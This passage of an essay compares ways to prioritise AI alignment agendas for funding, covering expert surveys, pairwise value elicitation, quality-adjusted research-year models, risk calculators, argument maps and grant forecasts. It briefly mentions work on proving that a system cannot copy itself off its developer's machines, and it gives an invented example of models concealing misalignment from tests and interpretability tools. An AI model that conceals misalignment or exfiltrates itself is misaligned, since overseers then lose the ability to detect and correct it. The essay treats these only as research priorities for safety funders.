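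Two projects in the exercise roughly match the contrast between evaluations and theory, though the exercise didn't compare alignment agendas. The experts gave similar importance scores to protocols for auditing AI companies and systems (36.83) and to mathematical proof that a system can't take certain dangerous actions, such as copying itself out of its developer's computers (35.20). Yet the estimated cost-effectiveness of auditing was 50 to 70 times as high, because of differences in the estimated effort and the number of existing projects. As with eliciting latent knowledge, the more theoretical work ranked lower because it was judged more difficult.

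Gekker and colleagues also converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had seen. On this scale, a few enthusiasts can outweigh a broad consensus. A project averages about 15 if two of 14 people rate it 5 and the rest rate it 3, but only 10 if all 14 rate it 4.

Applying this scale to the Institute's survey could reverse the order of two research areas. Feature and circuit analysis had a much lower average importance than evaluation methodology, 3.43 against 4.14. The published variance for evaluation methodology fits only one set of answers: four 5s, eight 4s and two 3s. Those convert to an average of 34. Two sets of answers are possible for feature and circuit analysis, and they convert to averages of 30 and 43. At 43, it would be well ahead of evaluation methodology without anyone having changed their rating. The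 wider scale is reasonable if a few research areas matter enormously more than the rest, but misleading if a 5 mostly reflects enthusiasm.

Three of the agenda's authors stand to gain from it. They work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and helped design the method. Standards for expert security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclosed this conflict of interest, including to the reviewers who checked their recommendations for bias. The workshop participants scored the projects independently, but the organisers chose the participants, the starting list and the formula.

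### Who gets invited

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) polled its attendees, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Each could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research was chosen by 15%, ranking it tenth of 14 options. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21% would have chosen it. Advocacy, policy and relations between the United States and China all ranked higher.

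If the attendees are right, interpretability, evaluations and theory could all be over-rewarded relative to advocacy, but it would still be unclear which of the three should lose funding first.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then recommended essays by prominent members of the same group before surveying the attendees. Those essays argued for more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that work. An organiser replied that attendees had voted the essays up themselves and many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic named five schools of thought concerned with existential risk, including MIRI's circle, academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently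 represented.

People also read the question differently. It asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each risk "on the current margin". Some may have imagined a larger budget and wanted more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, where more money for one cause meant less for another. Only the fixed-budget reading matches the test for over-reward.

Respondents were also divided by how soon they expected AI that could do almost every job. On average, they leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the danger that misaligned AI will take over. Those who expected such capable AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned strongly towards fewer. Inviting a few more people with short timelines could have reversed the overall result.

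### Putting a value on research directly

People can't use a rating from 1 to 5 to say that one project is worth a thousand times as much as another. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) used a method that allows such answers. He asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 pieces of writing in pairs, ranging from a forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. The researchers used an app to enter how many times as valuable one item was as another, and the app combined the answers.

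The six researchers ranked the items in fairly similar orders but disagreed about how much more valuable one was than another. For one researcher, the best item was worth about 100,000 times as much as the worst, and for another, about four trillion times. They also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers implied in three steps that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Each person had spent only an hour or two on the task.

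Sempere then tried a more careful procedure on real grants in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. He asked six researchers, four of whom had taken part before, to estimate the counterfactual value of nine grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made four years earlier. In one method they compared grants in pairs. In the other they sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with one member of its group, and then compared those reference grants with something larger, such as a year of Paul Christiano's work.

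Each estimate was a range that the researcher thought 90% likely to contain the true value. In many cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. The researchers had the same information both times, so the difference came from how Sempere asked. This is a serious problem for comparing agendas with such numbers, because even a single expert was more uncertain than they realised.

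About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. Most of their ranges now overlapped, but one researcher's range for a grant to study the global politics of AI at Oxford was wide enough to overlap with almost anything. It ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where all nine grants together were worth roughly 100. Other ranges were much narrower, including one from 48 to 90.

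Many of the researchers gave most of the total value to a single grant and thought several others were nearly worthless. If alignment research is like this, an agenda's average value depends mainly on whether it contains the one great success. Comparing typical projects from interpretability and theory, or averaging ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, would then miss most of what matters.

The blogger Scott Alexander invited readers with experience in alignment to compare the value of various goods with that of one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. He kept 50 of the 61 responses, dropping the rest mostly because the respondents failed a comprehension question. At the median, respondents valued $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared their values as much as eight extra researchers, or $125,000 per researcher, but individual answers varied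 widely. Giving more weight to experienced respondents, or to those Alexander trusted most, made little difference.

A commenter pointed out that adding one person to a MATS cohort costs only about a fifth or a quarter of $100,000, the figure to which Alexander had rounded the median. That would seem to make MATS an excellent investment if the extra person were as valuable as the typical graduate Alexander had asked about. But an extra place goes to someone the programme would otherwise have turned away, and experts who agree on the average value of a researcher can still disagree about the marginal value. The commenter argued that the two values differ little, because MATS mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same people, and because the sixth cohort was larger and, according to mentors, more skilled than earlier ones.

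Some of the other prices were harder to believe. Respondents valued a shift in US AI policy from an average outcome to a slightly better one at about $8 million. A critic thought this absurdly low, because the US government spends $6 trillion a year and can impose rules on every leading American lab. Another commenter replied that influential think tanks ask for grants of only $2–5 million, so $8 million might be enough to buy such a shift. Comparing answers with known costs can expose mistakes that averaging the answers would not reveal.

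None of these exercises estimated the value of interpretability relative to theory. Alexander's unit counts every technical researcher equally, whatever they work on. One could easily ask how many additional interpretability researchers are worth one additional theorist, but Sempere's results suggest that the same person might give a very different answer if asked in another way.

### Whether agreement means accuracy

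Sempere calls his group's convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. Estimates may converge during a discussion because someone mentions a relevant fact or because the group defers to whoever knows a grant best, but also because people give way to a confident speaker. One commenter on his earlier experiment cited research suggesting that evaluators who share their opinions give more weight to each other's criticisms than to their praise. Such a group would converge on safe choices and mark down anything unusual, which would often include theory.

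Averaging many opinions works well when people make different mistakes. If each pair of experts' errors has a correlation ρ, the average of n experts is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, 53 experts are worth about 3.2 independent ones. If all 515 people on the Institute's invitation list had answered, they would have been worth about 3.3. A larger sample of the same kind of people would barely help, while a sample that halved the correlation would nearly double the value of the panel.

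Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment experts, but there are reasons to think it is high. Most of the Institute's respondents who described their background had trained in computer science or machine learning. Alignment researchers also read the same forums, move between the same organisations and apply to the same few funders. Several contributed to more than one of these exercises. For example, Daniel Filan valued grants for Sempere and was one of the 17 interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety*, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave feedback on the Institute's survey and co-wrote the security agenda. Agreement among five such studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected groups would be.

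The essay *how do we know that good research is good* explains why this matters more in alignment than in most engineering. An unknown inventor could have proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible by building a machine that flew, but nobody can yet show that a method aligns a superintelligent system, so calling alignment research good means predicting that it will help. The essay compares the way researchers gain reputations to Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Researchers gain respect when respected researchers praise their work, and their own praise then counts for more. This works tolerably while people judge the research for themselves, but it gets worse when most of them defer to others' judgments.

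A critic replied that agreement need not come from reputation. If everyone multiplies 67 by 23 in their head, most will reach the same answer, and anyone who disagrees can ask to see the working. Alignment arguments can be checked too, but few of the experts in these surveys can have worked through the case for every area they rated.

AE Studio asked respondents to predict how the community would rate each research direction. Berg and colleagues found the predictions impressively accurate, which suggests that respondents know the prevailing opinion of each direction. The same people were wrong about other community opinions, such as when most researchers expected artificial general intelligence to arrive. A respondent who knows that colleagues favour evaluations may be influenced by their opinion, perhaps without noticing. But respondents may also agree because they have all heard the same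 good arguments.

The respondents generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment, and that current agendas did not cover the range of plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious. They have no direct evidence of this motive, and their company pursues neglected approaches that it would itself class as theory. But the respondents' answers show that researchers can consider an agenda the most promising one available and still think the field needs something else.

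Self-interest can also bias the ratings. The Institute recruited mainly by inviting researchers who had written important papers in each area, and told them at the start that their answers would guide funders. Respondents then rated the areas they knew best. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. We would expect this result if good opportunities are common, but also if most respondents thought their own work deserved $10 million.

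If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would hardly change, but it could be distorted if some areas have more insiders among their raters, or more generous ones. Suppose an area deserves 3.5 on both questions, for a promise score of 12.25, and its raters add half a point to each answer. Its score rises to 16, moving it from about 51st place to 19th. O'Brien and colleagues say they could not check for this bias because the survey was anonymous and did not record which areas people worked in.

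There is some evidence that raters do not always favour their own field or work. Three people rated research on how neural networks descend towards good solutions, a branch of deep-learning theory, and gave it an average of 2 for importance, although they had chosen that category as one they knew. In Sempere's first experiment, the researcher Linch Zhang valued one of his own posts much more highly than others did, but his estimate for another of his pieces was towards the low end of the group's range. He said he had little intuition for the counterfactual value of research unless he had thought about it deeply.

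Experts' opinions on tractability deserve more trust than their opinions on importance. Researchers regularly see projects in their own area succeed or stall within two years, so they can learn how fast the work goes. They get no similar feedback on whether solving a problem would prevent a catastrophe. So if experts agree that dangerous-capability tests can be improved quickly, that is fairly good evidence, but their agreement that such tests matter more than embedded agency is much weaker evidence, particularly if they have all heard the same argument for the tests.

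### How to test an expert panel

Sempere suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants without seeing the first group's answers. To compare agendas, organisers could recruit one panel from AI companies, another from academic mathematics and statistics, and a third from safety engineers in aviation or nuclear power. Every panellist would read the same short briefing on the cases for and against interpretability, evaluations and theory, then rate all three. If the panels agreed, shared employers and funders would be less likely to be the reason. A mistake in the briefing could still mislead all of them, so advocates of each agenda should write its case and critics should reply.

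Organisers could also test how much a definition matters by varying it at random. Half of each panel could judge what $10 million would achieve in two years, and the other half what it would achieve in ten. If theory ranked much higher over ten years, the deadline would explain much of its low rank in the Institute's survey. Organisers could check whether discussion spreads knowledge or conformity by recording everyone's estimates first and then having participants talk in several separate groups. If the groups settled on different answers, they couldn't all be right.

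Questions should also be conditional on a threat model, because the best agenda depends on the threat model, as the earlier table showed. Suppose two experts agree that an interpretability grant is worth 4 if models conceal misalignment and 1 if they don't. One thinks concealment is 70% likely, so she values the grant at 3.1. The other thinks it is 20% likely and values the grant at 1.6. If a survey collects only these totals, the experts appear to disagree about interpretability. If they gave their conditional values and credences separately, a funder could see that they agree about the research, and could apply a different credence to the same values.

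Where people disagree about the conditional values themselves, they could design a test together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, recommends this approach, called adversarial collaboration, for disputes that repeated rounds of questions fail to settle. The survey ranked risks by how dangerous they seemed but did not assess which could be reduced at reasonable cost. It proposes a further study of how effective and tractable the remedies are. The experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities, for which there are no historical frequencies to correct their guesses.

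The most useful check would be to compare the experts' predictions with later progress. The Institute collected its ratings between December 2024 and March 2025, so the two years in its definition of tractability end between December 2026 and March 2027. Judges who don't know the ratings could then decide how far each area has advanced, using the measures of progress that respondents suggested. The comparison would be fairest for areas that received roughly the $10 million specified in the question. Some areas may have, since Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas in 2025.

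Future surveys could make scoring easier by asking for probabilities of specific events, including uptake of research, and by recording each respondent's field. Organisers could then check whether respondents are more accurate about their own field or just more optimistic, measure how strongly the experts' errors are correlated, and give more weight to people who had predicted well. Funders would learn whose judgement to trust on how fast an agenda can progress. Learning whose judgement to trust on importance would take much longer, because a forecaster can correctly predict which papers and tools will be produced and still be wrong about which of them would prevent a catastrophe.

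## Impact models and forecasts of research value

An expert who gives a research area a single rating combines many judgements in a way nobody else can see. An impact model sets out each judgement as a separate estimate. It starts with something a funder can count, such as dollars or researchers, and multiplies or adds the estimates for each step to reach a measure of benefit. Some modellers stop at the amount of research a grant would buy, and others go on to estimate the effect on the risk of catastrophe.

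### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, commissioned models of programmes that draw people into safety research. The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. According to *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), one QARY is 2,000 hours of research that a scientist of average ability in machine learning does now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it.) Other work counts for more or less than this. Over a 60-year career, a participant produces

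QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt

Here s is a weight for the kind of researcher: 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. The term a is ability relative to the average, and h is the share of a full working year spent on research. The other terms are the relevance of the topic (r), productivity (p), a discount for later research (d) and the chance that the person is still working in AI (k). The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it, so the unit is meant to measure counterfactual value.

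Suppose a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists, and each has a 1% chance of switching from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for a whole career. Without discounts, that gives 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

A topic has a relevance of 10 if CAIS would give up ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on that topic. CAIS gave a relevance of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, and 100 to research on power aversion, which aims to make AI systems avoid seeking power. It gave 0 to topics it thought had little to do with safety.

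These weights strongly affect the results. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at a machine-learning conference, cost $65,000 and had an estimated benefit of 26 QARYs. The modellers estimated that a similar hypothetical prize for power aversion, with $15,000 less in awards, would produce 490 QARYs. That made it about 25 times as cost-effective, mainly because of the topic.

This exchange rate is almost the same as the test for over-reward, but it uses an hour of labour instead of a unit of reward. Anyone who knew the right weights for interpretability and theory would already have most of the answer. CAIS's published analyses don't state those weights, but its estimate for a single researcher can illustrate their effect. Paying a scientist with ten times the average ability to study trojans, which have a weight of 10, for a year gives 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, or 84 after discounts.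 If a funder gives interpretability a weight of 10 and theory a weight of 1, the same scientist would produce 84 QARYs in interpretability and 8.4 in theory. A funder with the opposite weights would get the opposite result, so the model's ranking of the two fields depends on the weights each funder chose.

The modellers asked practitioners which topics participants worked on and how a programme might change that, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They call this "not a robust method". They guessed, for instance, that the trojan competition would raise the average relevance of most entrants' later research from 5.05 to 5.15. They recommend comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. Such a study could measure how many people changed topic, but not how much safer the world was as a result.

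When the weights are not in dispute, the model can be more useful. CAIS's safety workshop cost $110,000 for 360 QARYs, an average of about 3,300 per million dollars. A hypothetical $35,000 version would yield 250, so the last $75,000 adds only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million, less than half the average. A funder can use this comparison to see when a programme is large enough.

The model doesn't similarly adjust for crowded topics, so a topic's relevance doesn't fall as more people work on it. Someone who took the weights literally would move every researcher to power aversion. To compare interpretability with theory, a modeller would need to estimate how the value of adding one more researcher changes with the size of each agenda.

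### What later research is worth

In the CAIS models, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today. An undergraduate about to start their third year might finish a PhD in eight years. Research done then would be worth 0.8⁸ = 0.168 times as much as research done now, so one year of research now would be worth about six years of research then. If research instead became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, the factor would be 1.2⁸ = 4.3, and one year of research now would be worth only about 0.23 years then. The value of the same future work differs by a factor of 26 between the two assumptions.

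The modellers justify the 20% discount by arguing that new research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability might have 20% more researchers now if it had begun a year earlier. They also think a 30% discount is plausible. They acknowledge that others expect the best safety work to need more advanced models and better concepts, which is close to Christiano's view that research becomes most useful when dangerous systems are near.

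In the argument from growth, the benefit is additional researchers. But more interpretability researchers are good only if the world needs more interpretability, which critics of the field's priorities doubt. The same argument also implies that a slow-growing agenda should have a lower discount rate than a fast-growing one.

A discount rate affects the ranking of programmes mainly when they produce research at different times. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compares four programmes, one of which is a university group that includes PhD students. The group ranks first at very high discount rates, because its members start doing research soon, and joint last at very low ones.

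The same could happen with alignment agendas. Suppose one grant pays for a research year of evaluations now, while another trains theorists who will do five research years of work eight years from now. If both kinds of work are equally relevant and research loses 20% of its value each year, the theory grant is worth 5 × 0.168 = 0.84 research years, slightly less than the evaluations grant. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, the theory grant is worth 21.5 research years.

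### From research to risk

Counting research years leaves out how much the research lowers risk. A first-year university student tried to include this step in a career calculator posted online in 2026. The calculator compares a career in AI safety with donating to global health charities. It assumes that every doubling of the field's total research effort cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5%:

R(n) = R₀ × 0.95^log₂(n/n₀)

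where n₀ is the effort so far, R₀ is the current risk and n is the effort after the new work. The student estimated that a new graduate would add 1.7 quality-adjusted years before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, to a field total of about 15,000. That is 0.00016 of a doubling, which would reduce the risk by about 0.0008% of its current level. The calculator then allows for the chance that someone else would have done the job.

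The 5% figure came from another forum user's suggestion of 5–10%. The student found no empirical basis for it and said that nobody had measured it. The calculator also used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which the student attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose 2022 estimate was 25%. The estimated risk reduction is proportional to this chance, so the forecasters' real figure would have made it 33 times as large. The student had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. After a member of Samotsvety pointed out the error, the student endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

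The formula treats the whole field as one agenda. Applied to each agenda separately, it would strongly favour small ones. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about ten times as many technical staff in interpretability as in theory. If past effort was in the same proportion, adding one researcher to theory would increase its total effort by about ten times as large a percentage as adding one to interpretability. The additional theorist would then do about ten times as much good, provided that doubling either agenda cut risk by the same percentage. The additional interpretability researcher would do more good only if doubling interpretability cut risk by more than about ten times as much as doubling theory. Nobody has measured either effect, so the formula would favour theory just because it is small.

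One reader said the biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm, as critics think RLHF did. The student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling lowers risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, for an average reduction of 8%. The reader thought that working out why earlier safety work had been harmful should come first and mattered more than adjusting the model's inputs.

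In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities introduced the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which has the possibility of harm built in. Users give a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, and a computer draws 150,000 random combinations. A project prevents human extinction in some draws and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened in others. The model's default settings give AI projects a "nontrivial" chance of backfiring.

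Users who opened the 2023 version reported more exact defaults for an AI project costing $8 billion or more. The project had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, the chance was 70% that the effect was good and 30% that it was bad, with a bad effect 30% as large as a good one. The possibility of a bad effect therefore lowers the project's expected value by only 13%, from 0.7 to 0.61 (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) times the value of a good effect, given that the project has an effect. If a bad effect were as large as a good one, the reduction would be 43%, and if it were more than 2.3 times as large, the project would do more harm than good on average. The developers had hoped to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion but could not agree on the values, and they told users to put very little trust in the defaults.

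Even with fixed inputs, the estimated value of a project that reduces extinction risk can be positive in one run and negative in the next. Suppose a project determines whether humanity survives in one out of 100,000 draws, preventing extinction in 70% of those cases and causing it in the rest. A run of 150,000 draws will contain 1.5 such cases on average. About 16% of runs will show more extinctions caused than prevented, and another 34% will show no net effect. Rethink Priorities found that the results stabilized only after billions of draws.

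Much of this variation comes from guesses about how long humanity will last and how fast it will spread through space. These guesses matter less when comparing alignment agendas, because a payoff they all share doesn't change their ranking. The chance of backfire can change the ranking, because it may differ between agendas. The reader who criticised the student's calculator favoured theoretical work partly because it doesn't directly help companies sell AI. A model could reflect this argument by giving theory a lower chance of backfire, but someone would still have to estimate how much lower.

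### A map of the disagreements

Another approach is to record how the arguments fit together before trying to calculate a total. David Manheim and colleagues did this in the MTAIR project. Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced a preliminary map of the main hypotheses about catastrophic risk from AI and the relationships between them. The map extends an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a literature review, expert consultation and a first software version into which users can enter probabilities.

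The result is a graph in which each point is a claim and each arrow shows that one claim affects the probability of another. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* explains that the project's software demonstration included a model by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent months breaking the argument for catastrophe into premises. A later project, AMTAIR, aims to automate that work by extracting such models from written arguments.

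An invented example shows how a graph could help compare agendas. Suppose a developer's training has a 30% chance of producing a model with concealed misalignment. Behavioural tests miss the problem 80% of the time, and when they do, interpretability tools miss it 50% of the time. The chance of undetected misalignment is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12%. One funder accepts these numbers, but another thinks a model that can fool the tests will usually fool the tools too, so she replaces 50% with 90% and gets 21.6%.

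| Grant (invented effects) | Reduction for the first funder | Reduction for the second funder |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: chance of concealed misalignment falls from 30% to 28% | 0.8 points | **1.44 points** |
| Evaluations: tests miss 75% of cases instead of 80% | 0.75 points | 1.35 points |
| Interpretability: tools miss 5 percentage points fewer cases | **1.2 points** | 1.2 points |

The interpretability grant is worth the same to both funders, but it ranks first for one and last for the other. When interpretability works badly, more of the misaligned models that pass the tests go unnoticed, so other ways of preventing or detecting them become more valuable. The funders can see that they disagree about a single number, and they could design an experiment to estimate it, for example by training models to deceive the tests and checking whether interpretability tools still work on them. They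 would also need evidence for the effects in the first column, which a map of the arguments cannot provide.

### Forecasts with and without a grant

In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate the effect of individual grants. An employee announced the results in a post and disclosed this interest. The AI forecaster assessed 18 proposals that were open to donors on 31 July. For each, it estimated the chance of a particular outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested or all of it. It read an average of 39 web pages per proposal and didn't contact the applicants.

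FutureSearch asked what the donation itself would change, as distinct from what funding indicates about a project. Donors usually fund projects they expect to succeed, so funding is already evidence that a project is promising. The forecast for giving nothing includes the possibility that other donors step in, so it partly accounts for how replaceable a donor is.

Comparing three of the proposals comes close to comparing agendas. Transluce builds tools for studying and evaluating AI models. Timaeus uses mathematics to study how a neural network's internal structure develops during training. Abram Demski works on the theory of "tiling agents", which concerns when an agent can trust a successor that reasons the same way it does.

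| Proposal | Full request | Outcome | Chance with no grant | Chance with full grant | Points gained per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | $1.96 million | Two leading labs or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | 21% | 31% | 5 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | Two unaffiliated safety groups or researchers use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | 5 |
| Demski | $144,000 | Two safety groups or researchers adopt his work | 22% | 33% | **76** |

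Per dollar, the theory grant looks about 15 times as good as the other two. Part of the advantage comes from the size of the request, since the first dollars of a grant often add the most value. The forecaster expected Demski's first $50,000 to add six percentage points and the remaining $94,000 to add five, and expected Transluce's first $500,000 to add four and the next $1.46 million to add six. But even the second part of Demski's grant would add about 53 points per million dollars, compared with eight for the first part of Transluce's.

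Timaeus is the most likely to reach its outcome, with or without the grant, and gains the least from the grant. The forecast implies only that the grant probably won't affect whether other researchers use Timaeus's methods, and it doesn't measure the quality of the work.

The outcomes also differ greatly. Transluce needs two leading labs or official institutes to document their use of its tools, while Demski needs two people or organisations working on safety to adopt his research. If Transluce's outcome would do more than 15 times as much good as Demski's, Transluce is the better use of money despite the table. That seems possible, because a lab can use a tool to decide whether to release a model, whereas a theorist who adopts Demski's work may still be years from anything a lab could use. But the theory might eventually prevent a catastrophe that the tools would miss. The funder has to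 judge how much good one outcome does relative to the other, just as CAIS had to judge the relative value of research topics.

FutureSearch states these limits fairly clearly, warning that the outcomes differ in impact and that the ranking doesn't show which proposals are most worthy. It was most surprised by the column showing how much full funding raises each forecast. The rise was large for some projects, such as ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI and whose forecast rose from 39% to 70% with $1 million. For others, the forecaster expected almost the same result without the money.

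These forecasts will be hard to check, because each project will receive only one level of funding. If Demski gets his grant and two groups adopt his work, nobody will learn whether they would have adopted it without the grant. Funders could get better evidence by choosing at random among many similar proposals, as some science funders already do, and comparing the winners with the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22% to 33% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 260 proposals in each group, far more than the 18 in this exercise.

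### Why uptake cannot test the charge

All 18 outcomes measure uptake, meaning that someone outside the project uses its results. FutureSearch chose uptake because impact is hard to measure and because uptake strongly suggests that the community finds work valuable. It ignored passing citations and social media attention, and counted only documented actions that required effort or resources from the outside party, which are better evidence of value than citations.

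Community approval can't test the claim that some agendas get more reward than they deserve, because that claim is partly that the community values the wrong work. Recognition is part of an agenda's reward, and uptake brings more recognition, as well as jobs and later grants. If labs favour results they can see and measure, that preference will give evaluations high uptake, and it is also why Wentworth thinks the field overvalues them.

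A grant that does more to increase the uptake of research can do less to prevent harm. Suppose a grant to agenda A raises the chance that people use its results by 10 percentage points, and 5% of the results people use go on to prevent serious harm. A grant to agenda B raises the chance of uptake by only 4 points, but 25% of the results people use go on to prevent serious harm. The grant to A adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percentage points to the chance of preventing serious harm, and the grant to B adds 0.04 × 0.25 = 1 point. A funder who compared the grants only by uptake would choose A, even with perfect forecasts.

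A complete lack of uptake is more informative, because a result that developers, governments and other researchers never use has few ways to reduce risk. A funder could reasonably stop supporting an agenda if nobody had used its results long after they should have become useful. For theory, though, the deadline would have to be later than 2028, and the first users might be other theorists.

### What explicit models are good for

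The best argument for these models is that they show which assumption is responsible for a disagreement. Take two funders who are considering a grant to train theorists. The first gives theory a relevance of 10, and the second gives it 1. The first thinks research gains 20% in value each year, while the second thinks it loses 20%, and the work is eight years away. They also estimate that 60% and 50% of the trainees will stay in the field. The first funder values the grant about 300 times as highly as the second:

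10 × 26 × 1.2 ≈ 310

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, timing accounts for 57% of their disagreement, relevance for 40% and staying in the field for 3%. If they had argued only about whether theory matters, they might have missed their larger disagreement about timing. A survey of how many trainees stay in the field would do little to resolve their disagreement.

When CAIS varied wages, job prospects and other less contentious inputs to its student programme models, only one change altered any programme's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about three or more. Yet *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates that switching between two plausible views on relevance could change the final impact by a factor of 1,000. Better data on the other inputs would therefore do little to settle which programmes deserve funding.

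Written assumptions are also easier to correct. One reader couldn't see how paying a single scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. Another worked out that the modellers had assumed exceptional ability and a highly relevant topic, and one of the modellers confirmed this and explained the discounts. A third found that the ability settings in the published parameter files were all equal to 1 and asked where the factor of ten came from. The forecaster could find the error in the student's calculator because the student had written down a number and a source instead of just saying that AI risk was low.

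Rethink Priorities made the same case in 2026, when it launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It argued that people who reject explicit models still rely on models in their heads, and that there is little reason to think those are better. A critic replied that such a project involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, and that half of the researchers he had identified on it had been strong advocates for animal welfare. The organisation's chief executive said those were not the project's main contributors and asked the critic to name a specific input he thought was wrong.

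Checking a model's inputs is better than guessing at the modeller's motives, but small choices that all lean the same way can have a large combined effect even if each one looks reasonable. If a modeller makes ten choices and each favours the same agenda by 20%, the combined effect is a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about six. Supporters of interpretability, evaluations and theory could each fill in the same model, so that funders could see how much the ranking depends on who chose the numbers.

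The new model has features needed to compare agendas. It estimates the value of the next dollar, lowers that value as a fund receives more money, and allows for projects that do harm. But the only AI safety option at launch was Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The model can help donors decide how much of a donation should go to AI safety, but Longview's grantmakers have to choose between the agendas.
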